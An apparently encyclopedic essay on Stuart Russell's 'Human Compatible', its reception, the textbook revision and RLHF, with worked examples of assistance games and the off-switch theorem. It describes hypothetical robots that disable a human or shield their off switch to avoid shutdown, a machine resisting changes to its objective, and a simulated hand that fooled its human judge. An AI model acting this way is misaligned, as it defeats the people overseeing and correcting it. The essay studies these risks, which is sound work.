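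The machine also needs to start with a sensible range of guesses. In one of Russell's examples, a robot becomes confident that someone values paperclips at 80 cents each, when she values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the value might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will correct its mistake. But Alexander points out that if it considers every possibility, it might learn only what she wants at 12:08 on one January morning. Russell admits that there is "no working example" of a system that handles this, though he thinks it fits within current ideas about machine learning.

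Russell also considers how robots should treat people other than their owners. Suppose everyone has a loyal robot, and Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan. Her robot might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Laws might forbid such tricks, but Russell expects a superintelligent machine to find loopholes in laws just as it would in a badly written objective. Robots that care about everyone equally raise what he calls the Somalia problem. Harriet's expensive robot would leave to help people in Somalia, who need it far more than she does, so nobody would buy one. Shah was less worried about the loyal robots. If everyone had one, he argued, people might punish antisocial behaviour much as they do now, although this depends on whether AI helps offenders more than it helps those who catch them.

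Even success carries a risk, since people who hand everything over to machines may forget how to run their own civilisation. John Gilbey, a computer scientist at Aberystwyth, notes in his Times Higher Education review that Russell cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) and expects the cure to be cultural rather than technical.

Russell was nevertheless optimistic that companies would want his kind of machine, because customers would pay for one that learned what they like. A busy person might pay a lot for an assistant that schedules meetings exactly as she likes. But that demand gives a company a reason to learn preferences, and no particular reason to build a machine that stays uncertain about them. The company could learn them as well as possible, treat the result as a fixed objective, and still sell the product.

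### Reviews and readers

General reviewers mostly liked the book. Ian Sample called it "the most important book on AI this year" in the Guardian, and Richard Waters praised its "bracing intellectual rigour" in the Financial Times. Kirkus Reviews found it "authoritative". James McConnachie was less enthusiastic in the Times, finding the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy. Mark Vernon, in his Church Times review *AI and forgetting being human*, was pleased that Russell avoided hype.

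Alexander thought the great achievement of *Human Compatible* was to sound normal. The best-known earlier book on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), was by a philosopher and full of outlandish scenarios. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and agreeing with most of it without alarm, though when he reread it carefully he found that the outlandish parts were all still there. He attributed this to Russell's method of starting with problems already in the news and then arguing that future machines will go wrong in the same way.

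But he also thought that the method made some of those problems seem more serious than they were. He doubted that forged videos were much worse than forged photographs, and cited studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers. He thought careless readers would miss Russell's qualifications on such points and come away terrified. This matters most for social media, because if that example is exaggerated, some readers accepted the criticism of fixed objectives on evidence that does not support it.

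*Human Compatible* made the longlist for the 2019 Financial Times and McKinsey business book prize. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian editions. According to the center's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), a British edition with a new afterword came out in September 2023. Publishers evidently expected people to buy the book, but these facts don't show that it persuaded anyone.

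There is some direct evidence that *Human Compatible* persuaded readers. Robin Lovelace (2021), who had never read a book on the subject, gave it five out of five in *Human compatible book review* and praised its "lucid proposal" for provably beneficial AI. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote for the publisher that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Yoshua Bengio, who also won the award, called it essential reading on machines that do what people ask and not what they intend. Both endorsements are of the problem Russell describes. Daniel Kahneman's endorsement also mentions a "novel solution", but he was a psychologist, not an AI researcher who would have to build it.

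People who worked on AI safety were keener on the book than on the proposal. Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's centre, wrote in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019) that the book would greatly help AI professionals, and called it "a key tool for outreach". But he found the design fragile because it depends on getting a series of components nearly right, including a model of the mistakes people make and a way for the machine to identify the human it is meant to serve. One commenter wondered why Russell had not described his agenda in more technical detail. Another answered that Russell had been busy with academics, policymakers and the book.

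### Could a superintelligent machine lack common sense?

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that he struggled to find any intelligence in Russell's imaginary robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Melanie Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist at Portland State University, developed the same objection in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an essay the New York Times published at the end of October. She used another of Russell's examples, a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of all the people.

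Mitchell argues that nobody could build such a machine, because general intelligence cannot be separated from other mental traits. In people, the ability to think is bound up with emotions, desires and social judgment. She expects that if anyone ever builds a generally intelligent machine, which she thought would take decades or centuries, its objectives will develop along with its common sense as it lives in human society, rather than being "inserted" by engineers. She also doubts that it would keep a computer's speed and precision, citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not", because people cannot use the fast machinery of their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. She concedes that she cannot prove any of this.

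Hofstadter's point is not much of an obstacle in practice, because a machine that is bad at arithmetic could use a calculator, as people do. The argument about goals is better, but Russell had already answered a version of it before her essay appeared. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that it might well understand them, but would have no reason to avoid them if they were not part of its objective. He appeals to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that intelligence does not determine what someone wants. Becoming a better driver does not make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

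That is a good answer to Brooks but only a partial answer to Mitchell. It depends on someone having put an objective into the machine, and she denies that generally intelligent machines will be made that way. Russell and Mitchell therefore disagree about how people will build such machines. Russell is right to worry if engineers keep supplying objectives and get general intelligence anyway, but the King Midas problem in its simple form disappears if the objectives have to develop from experience.

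Even then, Mitchell's conclusion that there is nothing to fear does not follow, because people acquire values by living in society and some acquire terrible ones. A machine that picked up goals from its surroundings would also break Russell's first principle, which allows it no aim except to satisfy human preferences. In *Existential risk from AI*, an interview with Mitchell, Jeremie Harris mentions that she and Russell also discussed the subject on the Munk Debates podcast.

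### The coffee robot on Facebook

On 26 September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in Scientific American that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it seek dominance (*Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador 2019). LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell joined the discussion in the comments, and someone later copied the exchange to a forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

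Russell turned his coffee robot into a small decision problem. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button, because nothing in the robot's objective counts against harming her. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is then 0.99 if it leaves her alone and 1 if it presses the button.

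Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. In the example, if attacking the human would stop the robot getting the coffee 5% of the time, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, so the robot leaves her alone. He is therefore right about weak robots, but the robot presses the button whenever its attack is less likely to fail than she is to interfere, and a more capable robot will fail less often. Zador added that a robot with unlimited power could put a force field round its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

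LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody builds them. Designers would add terms to the objective to rule out bad behaviour, and add more when something unforeseen happened. If those measures failed, he thought a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

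A safeguard works only if someone thinks of it, so a large penalty for harming people would stop the robot from pressing its button but not from building the force field. Russell pointed out that people were already leaving out safeguards, and gave the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had said that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later dropped time spent as a measure. Russell replied that it had stopped because it had been using the wrong objective, on a system that connected with billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found this unremarkable because, in his view, something had gone wrong and the company had fixed it.

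Facebook is useful evidence for both Russell and LeCun, because capable engineers chose a bad objective and were able to change it. It does not show whether they could change the objective of a machine that understood what they were doing. LeCun expected machines to be easier to control than people because engineers can alter them directly. But a machine has the same reason to stop engineers from changing its objective as to stop them from switching it off, since either would make it less likely to achieve its present objective. LeCun did not address this, and Russell, oddly, did not press him on it.

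Bengio, trying to keep the discussion civil, suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He also said he liked Russell's use of uncertainty, because a machine unsure of the consequences would act conservatively. He was the only one of Russell's fellow researchers in the thread to say anything in favour of the design. LeCun thought the discussion premature. He said that systems in 2019 learned in advance and then carried out their task without further regard to the objective, so they could not depart from it on their own. That fairly described most products at the time, but Russell was worried about later ones.

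By the end, LeCun was proposing three points on which everyone could agree: nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, people must be able to update it, and they should be able to train parts of it through simple interaction, as parents do with children. He was not defending fixed objectives, and some readers of the book similarly complained that hardly anyone defends the standard model.

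Russell replied on Facebook, "check the textbook!", referring to one he had co-written. The complaint does little to weaken his criticism, which is of a habit rather than a doctrine. It has more force against his remedy, because an engineer who corrects objectives whenever they cause trouble may feel that she has already left the standard model behind. Her machine still treats each new objective as final until people change it, whereas Russell's would operate on the assumption that its objective may be wrong. The examples of coffee and airports do not make that difference very clear.

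### Christian's book and the Reith Lectures

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought some of the same ideas to general readers by writing about the people who had worked on them. Christian, a science writer, ends the book with a chapter on inference and one on uncertainty. He introduces inverse reinforcement learning with Russell wondering what the way people walk is meant to optimise, then describes experiments in which Russell's students and others tried to infer a goal from behaviour. The chapter on uncertainty starts with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 distrusted a computer's report of incoming American missiles, and includes Hadfield-Menell's work on off switches.

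Christian gives Russell's design no special position. He discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning alongside methods in which people compare two clips of a machine's behaviour, and uncertainty about the objective alongside efforts to make neural networks detect when they are likely to be wrong. Russell wants his approach to replace the foundations of the field, but a reader of Christian could reasonably take it for one promising line of research among several, which was closer to how most researchers saw it.

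Russell reached a larger audience in 2021 through the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series that began in 1948. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) describes him as the first computer scientist to give them. His four lectures covered AI in general, warfare, the economy, and how people could keep control of the machines.

Russell criticised fixed objectives in the first of his Reith Lectures. World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary in a party magazine, highlights this criticism and his remark that it is silly to blame corporations for maximising profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". The criticism evidently made sense to people whose main interest was capitalism.

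Russell presented his criticism in the opening Reith Lecture and his remedy in the last, where he argued for machines designed to be uncertain about what people want. He recorded the last lecture at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle, and *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from the British public research funder UKRI, gives the broadcast date as 22 December.

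## The fourth edition of the standard textbook, 2020

Russell and Peter Norvig were already revising *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* when Russell wrote "check the textbook!" on Facebook in 2019. In the third edition, from 2009, agents pursue whatever objective their designers supply. Pearson published the fourth edition on 28 April 2020. A textbook reaches most of its readers before they have formed the habit of designing agents this way, which *Human Compatible* had to persuade AI researchers to give up.

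Pearson's list of changes for Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes a more general definition of AI systems, under which an agent "may be uncertain about the true objectives" of the people it works for. In the preface, Russell and Norvig say they used to define the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with the designers supplying the utility. They no longer assume that the system knows the objective, so it has to learn what to maximise and behave sensibly while it is still learning.

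The preface to the third edition lists no similar change. In it, Russell and Norvig promised more coverage of environments that an agent can only partly observe, and new models for an agent that is unsure what objects exist. By 2010, the textbook's agents could be uncertain about their environment, but they still took their objective as given.

A fixed objective is the special case in which the machine gives a single objective a probability of 1, so every old algorithm still counts as AI under the new definition. This let Russell and Norvig change the definition while leaving the algorithms mostly unchanged. Both prefaces define the field, in the same words, as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, without mentioning objectives.

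The fourth edition also has more on machine learning and less on knowledge that engineers write by hand. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig wrote that the role of learning favoured "explicit knowledge representation and reasoning", but they dropped the remark in 2020. The book was therefore moving away from the explicit systems that best suit Russell's design, even though its new definition required more of those systems.

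### The criticism in the first five pages

Chapter 1 sorts definitions of AI by whether they require a machine to be humanlike or rational, and by whether they concern its thought or its behaviour. Russell and Norvig choose rational behaviour. They see little value in building machines that pass as human, and point out that aeronautical engineers do not try to build aircraft that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

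In section 1.1.4, Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it is uncertain. They like this definition partly because it covers more than logical deduction. Someone who snatches a hand from a hot stove acts rationally without deducing anything. The definition is also mathematically precise, so researchers can often derive an agent that provably meets it. But people still have to supply the objective, and Russell and Norvig call this arrangement the standard model. Their only refinement at this point is that real machines lack the time to compute perfect choices and must settle for good ones.

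Section 1.1.5 of *Artificial Intelligence*, "Beneficial machines", then takes about a page to explain why students should not rely on the standard model. Russell and Norvig call it a useful guide that is "probably not the right model in the long run". Their main example is a self-driving car. Reaching the destination safely sounds like a complete objective, but every journey carries some risk, and the car can avoid it all only by staying in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how sharply it may brake with a passenger inside. This is a better example than the coffee robot, because engineers face these questions long before a machine is clever enough to resist being switched off.

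Even a chess-playing machine can cause trouble if it can reason about more than the board. It might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make distracting noises, or take over other computers to get more processing power.

LeCun had argued on Facebook that engineers would correct bad objectives as they found them. Russell and Norvig agree that this works in a laboratory or a simulator, where AI systems spent most of the field's history, because engineers there can reset the system, change the objective and try again. They say this approach is no longer viable when capable systems act in the real world. That is too sweeping for ordinary products, because companies routinely correct software in use, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. But it is true of any mistake that nobody can undo, and of any machine that can prevent people from correcting it.

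The section ends with a short outline of Russell's design. Students have to take the design on trust at first, because the argument for it comes hundreds of pages later.

The warning follows in section 1.5, on the risks and benefits of AI, which includes the gorilla problem and King Midas. The third edition had also mentioned the danger from superintelligent machines. A forum post that reproduced the new passages pointed out that the worry had moved from a survey of other people's opinions to the introduction, where Russell and Norvig express it as their own.

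They also give students a reason for hope. If superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, people would be wise to hesitate before opening it. But people design AI systems, so if the machines ever take control, the cause will be a design failure that better design could have prevented. This argument assumes that designers decide what their machines will pursue, which was a fair description of most systems in the book but fits large language models much less well.

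### Where the design appears

Russell and Norvig admit that the rest of the book does not match the new definition. They call it "perhaps unfortunate" that researchers had done almost all their work within the standard model, so almost all the book's technical material belongs to that model too. They then direct the reader to a few early results outside it. Chapter numbers depend on the edition, since the Global edition has an extra chapter and a slightly different order. The page counts below come from the Global edition's contents list.

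| Subject | US chapter | Global chapter | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the standard model | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Risks and benefits of AI | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unknown preferences, including the off switch | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| Assistance games | 18 | 17 | part of a 21-page section |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 22 | 23 | 3 |
| Humans and robots | 26 | 26 | 7 |
| Safety | 27 | 28 | part of a 19-page section on ethics |

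The section on the off switch immediately follows one on the value of information, on which its result depends. The introduction overstates that result when it states that the book will prove a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, because the robot that valued the hotel booking at somewhere between 0 and 60 was also uncertain but gained nothing by asking.

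The textbook introduces assistance games in its section on non-cooperative game theory, even though the two players, a person and her robot, have the same payoff. In game theory, "non-cooperative" means only that the players cannot make binding agreements, and the person and robot have no such agreement about what her gestures mean.

The chapter on reinforcement learning spends about twenty pages on how a machine can learn from rewards that someone has already defined, then three on inverse reinforcement learning. Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of the assistance game, contributed the robotics chapter. Its section on people and robots is seven pages long, the longest in the table apart from those that also cover unrelated subjects. Robotics needs such material anyway, because a robot that shares a road or a kitchen with people has to work out what they are trying to do.

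The chapter on ethics and safety returns to two difficulties from *Human Compatible*: people's choices are an imperfect guide to their preferences, and those preferences may be inconsistent, whether within one person or across a group.

The chapters on search, planning and learning still assume that someone supplies the objective, whether as a destination, a description of the goal, a reward function or a measure of error. This is often harmless because, as Russell and Norvig say, a task like finding the shortest path comes with its objective built in.

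The sections in the table that deal only with the new material or its background total about 18 pages. Including all of the game theory and ethics sections would bring the total to 58 of the 1,055 pages of main text, or 5.5%, but most of those 40 extra pages are about other things. If assistance games and safety take up three or four of those pages each, the total is about 25 pages, or between 2% and 3% of the book. Russell and Norvig estimate that a quarter of the fourth edition is completely new, so roughly a tenth of the new material would concern their change to the definition of the field.

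### Paperclips and staples, worked through

The textbook's example of an assistance game is the paperclips and staples game from Russell's 2019 slides, in which a paperclip is worth *θ* dollars to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The slides cover the case where *θ* is 0.49. A full solution gives the best move for every value of *θ*, with the machine again treating all values as equally likely at the start.

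Suppose the machine's average estimate of *θ* is *m*. The expected value is then 90*m* for 90 paperclips, 90(1 − *m*) for 90 staples, and 50 for 50 of each. The machine should therefore make 90 paperclips only if *m* is above 5/9, or about 0.556, and 90 staples only if *m* is below 4/9. Otherwise it should make 50 of each.

The human's simplest strategy is to make two of whichever item she prefers. If she makes two paperclips, the machine infers that *θ* is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

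Once she knows how the machine will respond, she can do better. Making one of each brings her 1 + 50 = 51 dollars, whatever *θ* is. Making two paperclips brings her 2*θ* + 90*θ* = 92*θ* dollars, so she should do that only if *θ* is above 51/92, about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples only if *θ* is below 41/92, about 0.446.

If she chooses two paperclips, the machine now infers that *θ* is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of 0.777. If she chooses one of each, it infers that *θ* is between 0.446 and 0.554, with an average of 0.5. The machine's best responses are the same as before, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

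The table shows what the human gets under different arrangements, averaged over all values of *θ*.

| Arrangement | Average value to the human |
|---|---|
| The machine ignores what she makes | $51.50 |
| She makes two of her favourite, and the machine makes 90 more | $69.00 |
| She teaches the machine, as in the equilibrium | $69.27 |
| The machine knows *θ* from the start | $69.28 |

The human has only three possible signals, but they convey almost everything the machine could use. Nearly all the gain comes from having a machine that learns from her at all, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could already do. Deliberate teaching adds 27 cents on average, though someone with nearly equal preferences can gain up to five dollars from it. It would also matter more in a game where natural behaviour revealed less. The game illustrates very well how a shared payoff gives a person a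 reason to teach, but it is weak evidence that such teaching helps much in practice.

The game has another equilibrium in which the signals are reversed, so that both players take two paperclips as a request for staples. The human then loses a little on the two items she makes herself, but she still gets 90 of the kind she wants, so neither player gains by abandoning this code unilaterally. The average value is $68.28, only about a dollar less.

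The danger is that the two players might use different codes. If someone who values paperclips at 90 cents makes two of them, the machine should make 90 more, giving her $82.80 in value. If it reads her choice backwards and makes 90 staples, she gets $10.80. Nobody would use the reversed code with paperclips, but people do say "no, don't bother" when they would like some help. Even a machine that solves the game perfectly may still have to find out which code its owner uses.

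### 1,500 universities

Newspapers and broadcasters often introduce Russell by the reach of his textbook. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) says it is used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV gives the same figures. Both articles are about people losing control of AI, and the figures give readers reason to believe that Russell knows the subject. The textbook has therefore helped to spread his warning even among people who don't read it.

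The number is much weaker evidence of what students learn. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig mentioned a list on the book's website of over 1,000 schools that had used it, and in the preface to the fourth they put the number at over 1,400. Those schools must have used earlier editions, since the fourth was not yet on sale. If the figure of 1,500 comes from the same list, more than nine in ten of the universities on it adopted the book before it contained the new definition. Many have presumably moved to the new edition since, but they chose the book for its chapters on search, logic and probability.

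A university that uses the book may not teach all of it. The US edition has 28 chapters, and Russell and Norvig allow about a week of lectures for each, so the whole book takes two semesters. For a one-semester course, they suggest using a selection of chapters. If a teacher instead covered the first 14 in order, students would read the criticism of fixed objectives in the first week but never reach the off switch, assistance games or inverse reinforcement learning.

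Few teachers can be that mechanical, and a course on decision-making or robotics would include some of the later chapters. But even in those chapters the new material tends to come near the end, where a lecturer who is running late can most easily leave it out. Not counting the summaries, "Unknown Preferences" is the last section of its chapter, and inverse reinforcement learning is the second to last of its own. The course syllabuses linked from many entries on the website's list are a better guide to what students study than the number of schools. A syllabus that assigns chapter 1 shows that students meet the criticism, but it would also have to assign parts of chapters 16, 18 or 22 to show that they learn how the design works.

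### A fifth edition?

In November 2026, Russell told the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, in the interview *TI pioneer*, that he thought updating the book would not take a very big revision. He and Norvig put the fourth edition together in 2019, and it already explains how to build transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, and how to train them on huge amounts of text. It also prints some output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

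Russell would begin a fifth edition by reporting that language models and their training data have grown. He would add reasoning, in which a model works on a problem before answering. He would also add post-training, in which developers further train a model that has learned from text, so that it is helpful and polite and refuses some requests. He would keep the older chapters because he regards the excitement about language models as a fashion, like the one for expert systems in the 1980s. Researchers who kept working on neural networks through that boom made today's language models possible.

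Russell spoke of the new edition only as something he and Norvig might write. Pearson's 2024 release of the Global edition of their *Artificial Intelligence* is still the fourth edition.

None of these additions would move the search, planning or learning chapters away from fixed objectives. Russell had written in 2022 that researchers would have to rebuild those areas, and a textbook can describe the new methods only after someone has developed them. His answer about keeping up with the field shouldn't be given too much weight, since elsewhere in the interview he still recommended his design, proposing uncertainty about objectives as a cure for chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. The short English version, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), gives that proposal one sentence.

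Russell also told ERR that he had missed the problem with the standard model when he wrote the first edition. The idea of an agent that maximises a measure of performance described route-finding, games and robotics well, and it united the field's scattered work in a single framework. Yet the first edition contained examples of the problem, involving an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

A new edition might also have to revise the criticism of fixed objectives. Russell said at the Hindustan Times conference that from the late 1950s until about 2020 researchers tried to build machines that behave rationally, and that they then "started just imitating human beings". The fourth edition came out that same year, so students were learning what was wrong with fixed objectives just as the most prominent systems began to get their behaviour in another way. A language model does have a fixed objective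 in training, which is to predict the next word, but nobody writes down the goals it picks up from human text, and correcting the designers' stated objective would not remove them. Russell now worries that these goals include staying alive and gaining power, because the people who wrote the text wanted those things.

Post-training brings explicit objectives back, since developers reward some answers and discourage others. Russell told ERR that its broader purpose is to make systems act in people's interests, which was also the purpose of the assistance game. His statement that nobody was working on it in 2019 is not quite right, because researchers had published the basic method of learning from human feedback in 2017.

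## What AI companies adopted instead, 2017 to 2022

The 2017 method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a machine's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and developers train the machine to score well on it. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all used it on language models. Like Russell, RLHF's developers started from the observation that people can seldom write down what they want. But RLHF leaves out his remedy, because the machine pursues the fitted reward as if it were certainly right.

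### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that the method worked with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They cite Russell among the people who had warned that a machine's objective might not match human values. In one experiment they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour to make.

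OpenAI then spent several years applying the method to text. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, describes InstructGPT, the version that became a product. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict the next word. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these examples.

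The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave OpenAI a preference between every pair. OpenAI used these preferences to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The training assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

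This is a logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model that had imitated the contractors. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximise is, on average:

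*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here π is the probability that the new model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the earlier model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of 2.3β. Without the penalty, the new model tends to produce odd text that scores well only because it is unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

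People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022.

### A learned reward is still a fixed one

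Christiano and colleagues did measure uncertainty. They trained several reward models on the same comparisons and asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most. But they used the disagreement only to choose questions. They trained the robot to maximise the average of the models' scores, which gave it no incentive to slow down or ask when the models disagreed.

The second half of RLHF is therefore the standard model with an objective learned from people, and it can fail in the same way. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the method described a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging thought it was holding the object. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with text in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). When they pushed a model too hard towards high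 scores, the scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less.

The penalty for drifting limits this damage, but it is a crude kind of caution because its strength does not depend on how much anyone knows about the request. A model incurs the same penalty for changing its answer whether the contractors covered the subject thoroughly or never considered it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by DeepMind researchers, made it a principle to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. This is a sensible way to organise engineering, since one team can improve the reward model while another improves the training. But it also removes the connection between learning and acting that Russell cared about most, because the part that acts no longer has any reason to find out more about what people want.

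### The pie crust

Rohin Shah, who had reviewed *Human Compatible* in his newsletter, worked out the disadvantages of the separation. He presented the argument at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020 in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper written with Russell and others, and later explained it on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning.

In his main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can either guess the filling or wait until she gets home. But all three pies have the same crust, so a robot in an assistance game can make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she arrives, and then finish the pie. A system that separates learning from acting cannot form a plan like this, which depends on an answer it does not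 have yet.

The separation also leads to silly questions. A household robot trying to learn all its owner's preferences might ask when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers are relevant to her reward function. To see that the last question can wait, the robot has to predict what is likely to happen and what it will be doing, and the part that acts makes those predictions.

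In Shah's third example, the robot doesn't need to ask questions. While loading the dishwasher, it sees someone getting out ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. It learns what the person wants in time to help with that pie, whereas a system that separates learning from acting could help only with the next one.

Shah and colleagues also prove that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game with two phases. In the first, the human and robot only communicate. In the second, the robot acts but learns nothing more about the human's preferences. Under these restrictions, the old argument for averaging away uncertainty about the objective is correct.

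Shah says on TalkRL that alternating between learning and acting, with ten steps of each at a time, doesn't solve the problem, though people often suggested it. During each stretch of acting, the robot still plans as though it will never learn anything else, so it has no reason to leave the filling until later. Companies do alternate. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons while the robot was training, and Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that they updated their models with fresh feedback about once a week. This usefully keeps the reward model up to date, but it gives the language model no reason to postpone a decision until the next update.

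### Is RLHF an assistance game?

Given Shah's proof, the training that companies adopted can be roughly described as a special case of Russell's design. The contractors communicate, then the model acts, and everyone involved hopes that its actions will serve people's preferences.

The proof, however, is about an ideal learner that averages over every reward function that fits the evidence. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fitted only one, which may be far from that average on answers unlike any the contractors ranked. The rankings also came from contractors rather than later users, who have preferences of their own. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so their rankings do not describe a single person's preferences either.

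The term "assistance game" also becomes less informative the more broadly people use it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he takes "a pretty broad view" of what counts as one. If the term covers any machine that learns its goal from people, RLHF easily qualifies, but nobody has proved anything reassuring about so large a class. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, groups RLHF with assistance games for a different reason, which is that both optimise towards a formal object standing for human values, and argues that the danger comes when that object stops changing. The two differ considerably in this respect, because a company freezes its reward model before training finishes, while the machine in an assistance game keeps revising its beliefs, at least among the possibilities its designers gave it.

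The off-switch theorem depends on a person still being able to give the robot information when it has to choose, which the two-phase version leaves out. In RLHF, the communication ends before the model acts. Companies usually release the product without the reward model, and the released network contains no explicit distribution over what its user wants. The network may well stop when told to if the contractors preferred models that did, but the theorem doesn't cover this trained habit.

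Clarifying questions are a small example of the difference. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and there is a 60% chance that the user intends the more common one. A right guess is worth 1 to her and a wrong guess is worth 0, so guessing the more common meaning is worth 0.6 on average. If the model asks first, it will get the answer right, but the delay reduces the value to 0.9, which is still better than guessing. However, InstructGPT's training ended each episode after one response, so a question earned only the reward model's score for the question itself, with no credit for the better answer it would have led to. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model would ideally ask about ambiguous requests but usually guessed.

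RLHF does not have to produce this result. Shah distinguishes between how developers train a system and how it then behaves, and notes that human feedback could train a machine to act like the robot with the pie crust. Contractors would have to judge whole conversations and reward questions that turned out to be useful. Even then, the company could report only that its model asked good questions when tested.

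### When the owner makes mistakes

The theorem has weaknesses even for a machine that really does play the off-switch game. In the hotel example, where the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60, asking was worth 18 and booking at once was worth 10, but the value for asking assumed that the owner never gives the wrong answer.

Suppose instead that she errs with probability *e*, whatever the hotel is worth. Good bookings would contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 if she always accepted them, but she accepts them with probability 1 − *e*. Bad bookings would contribute 0.4 × −20 = −8 if she always accepted them, but she accepts them with probability *e*. Asking is therefore worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*, which falls below 10 when *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 31%.

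Few people would get nearly a third of such decisions wrong. But the robot becomes much less tolerant as it grows more confident:

| The robot's belief about *U* | Book at once | Ask and wait | Error rate above which it books without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 − 26*e* | 31% |
| Uniform, −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41*e* | 1.2% |
| Uniform, +10 to +60 | 35 | 35 − 35*e* | 0% |

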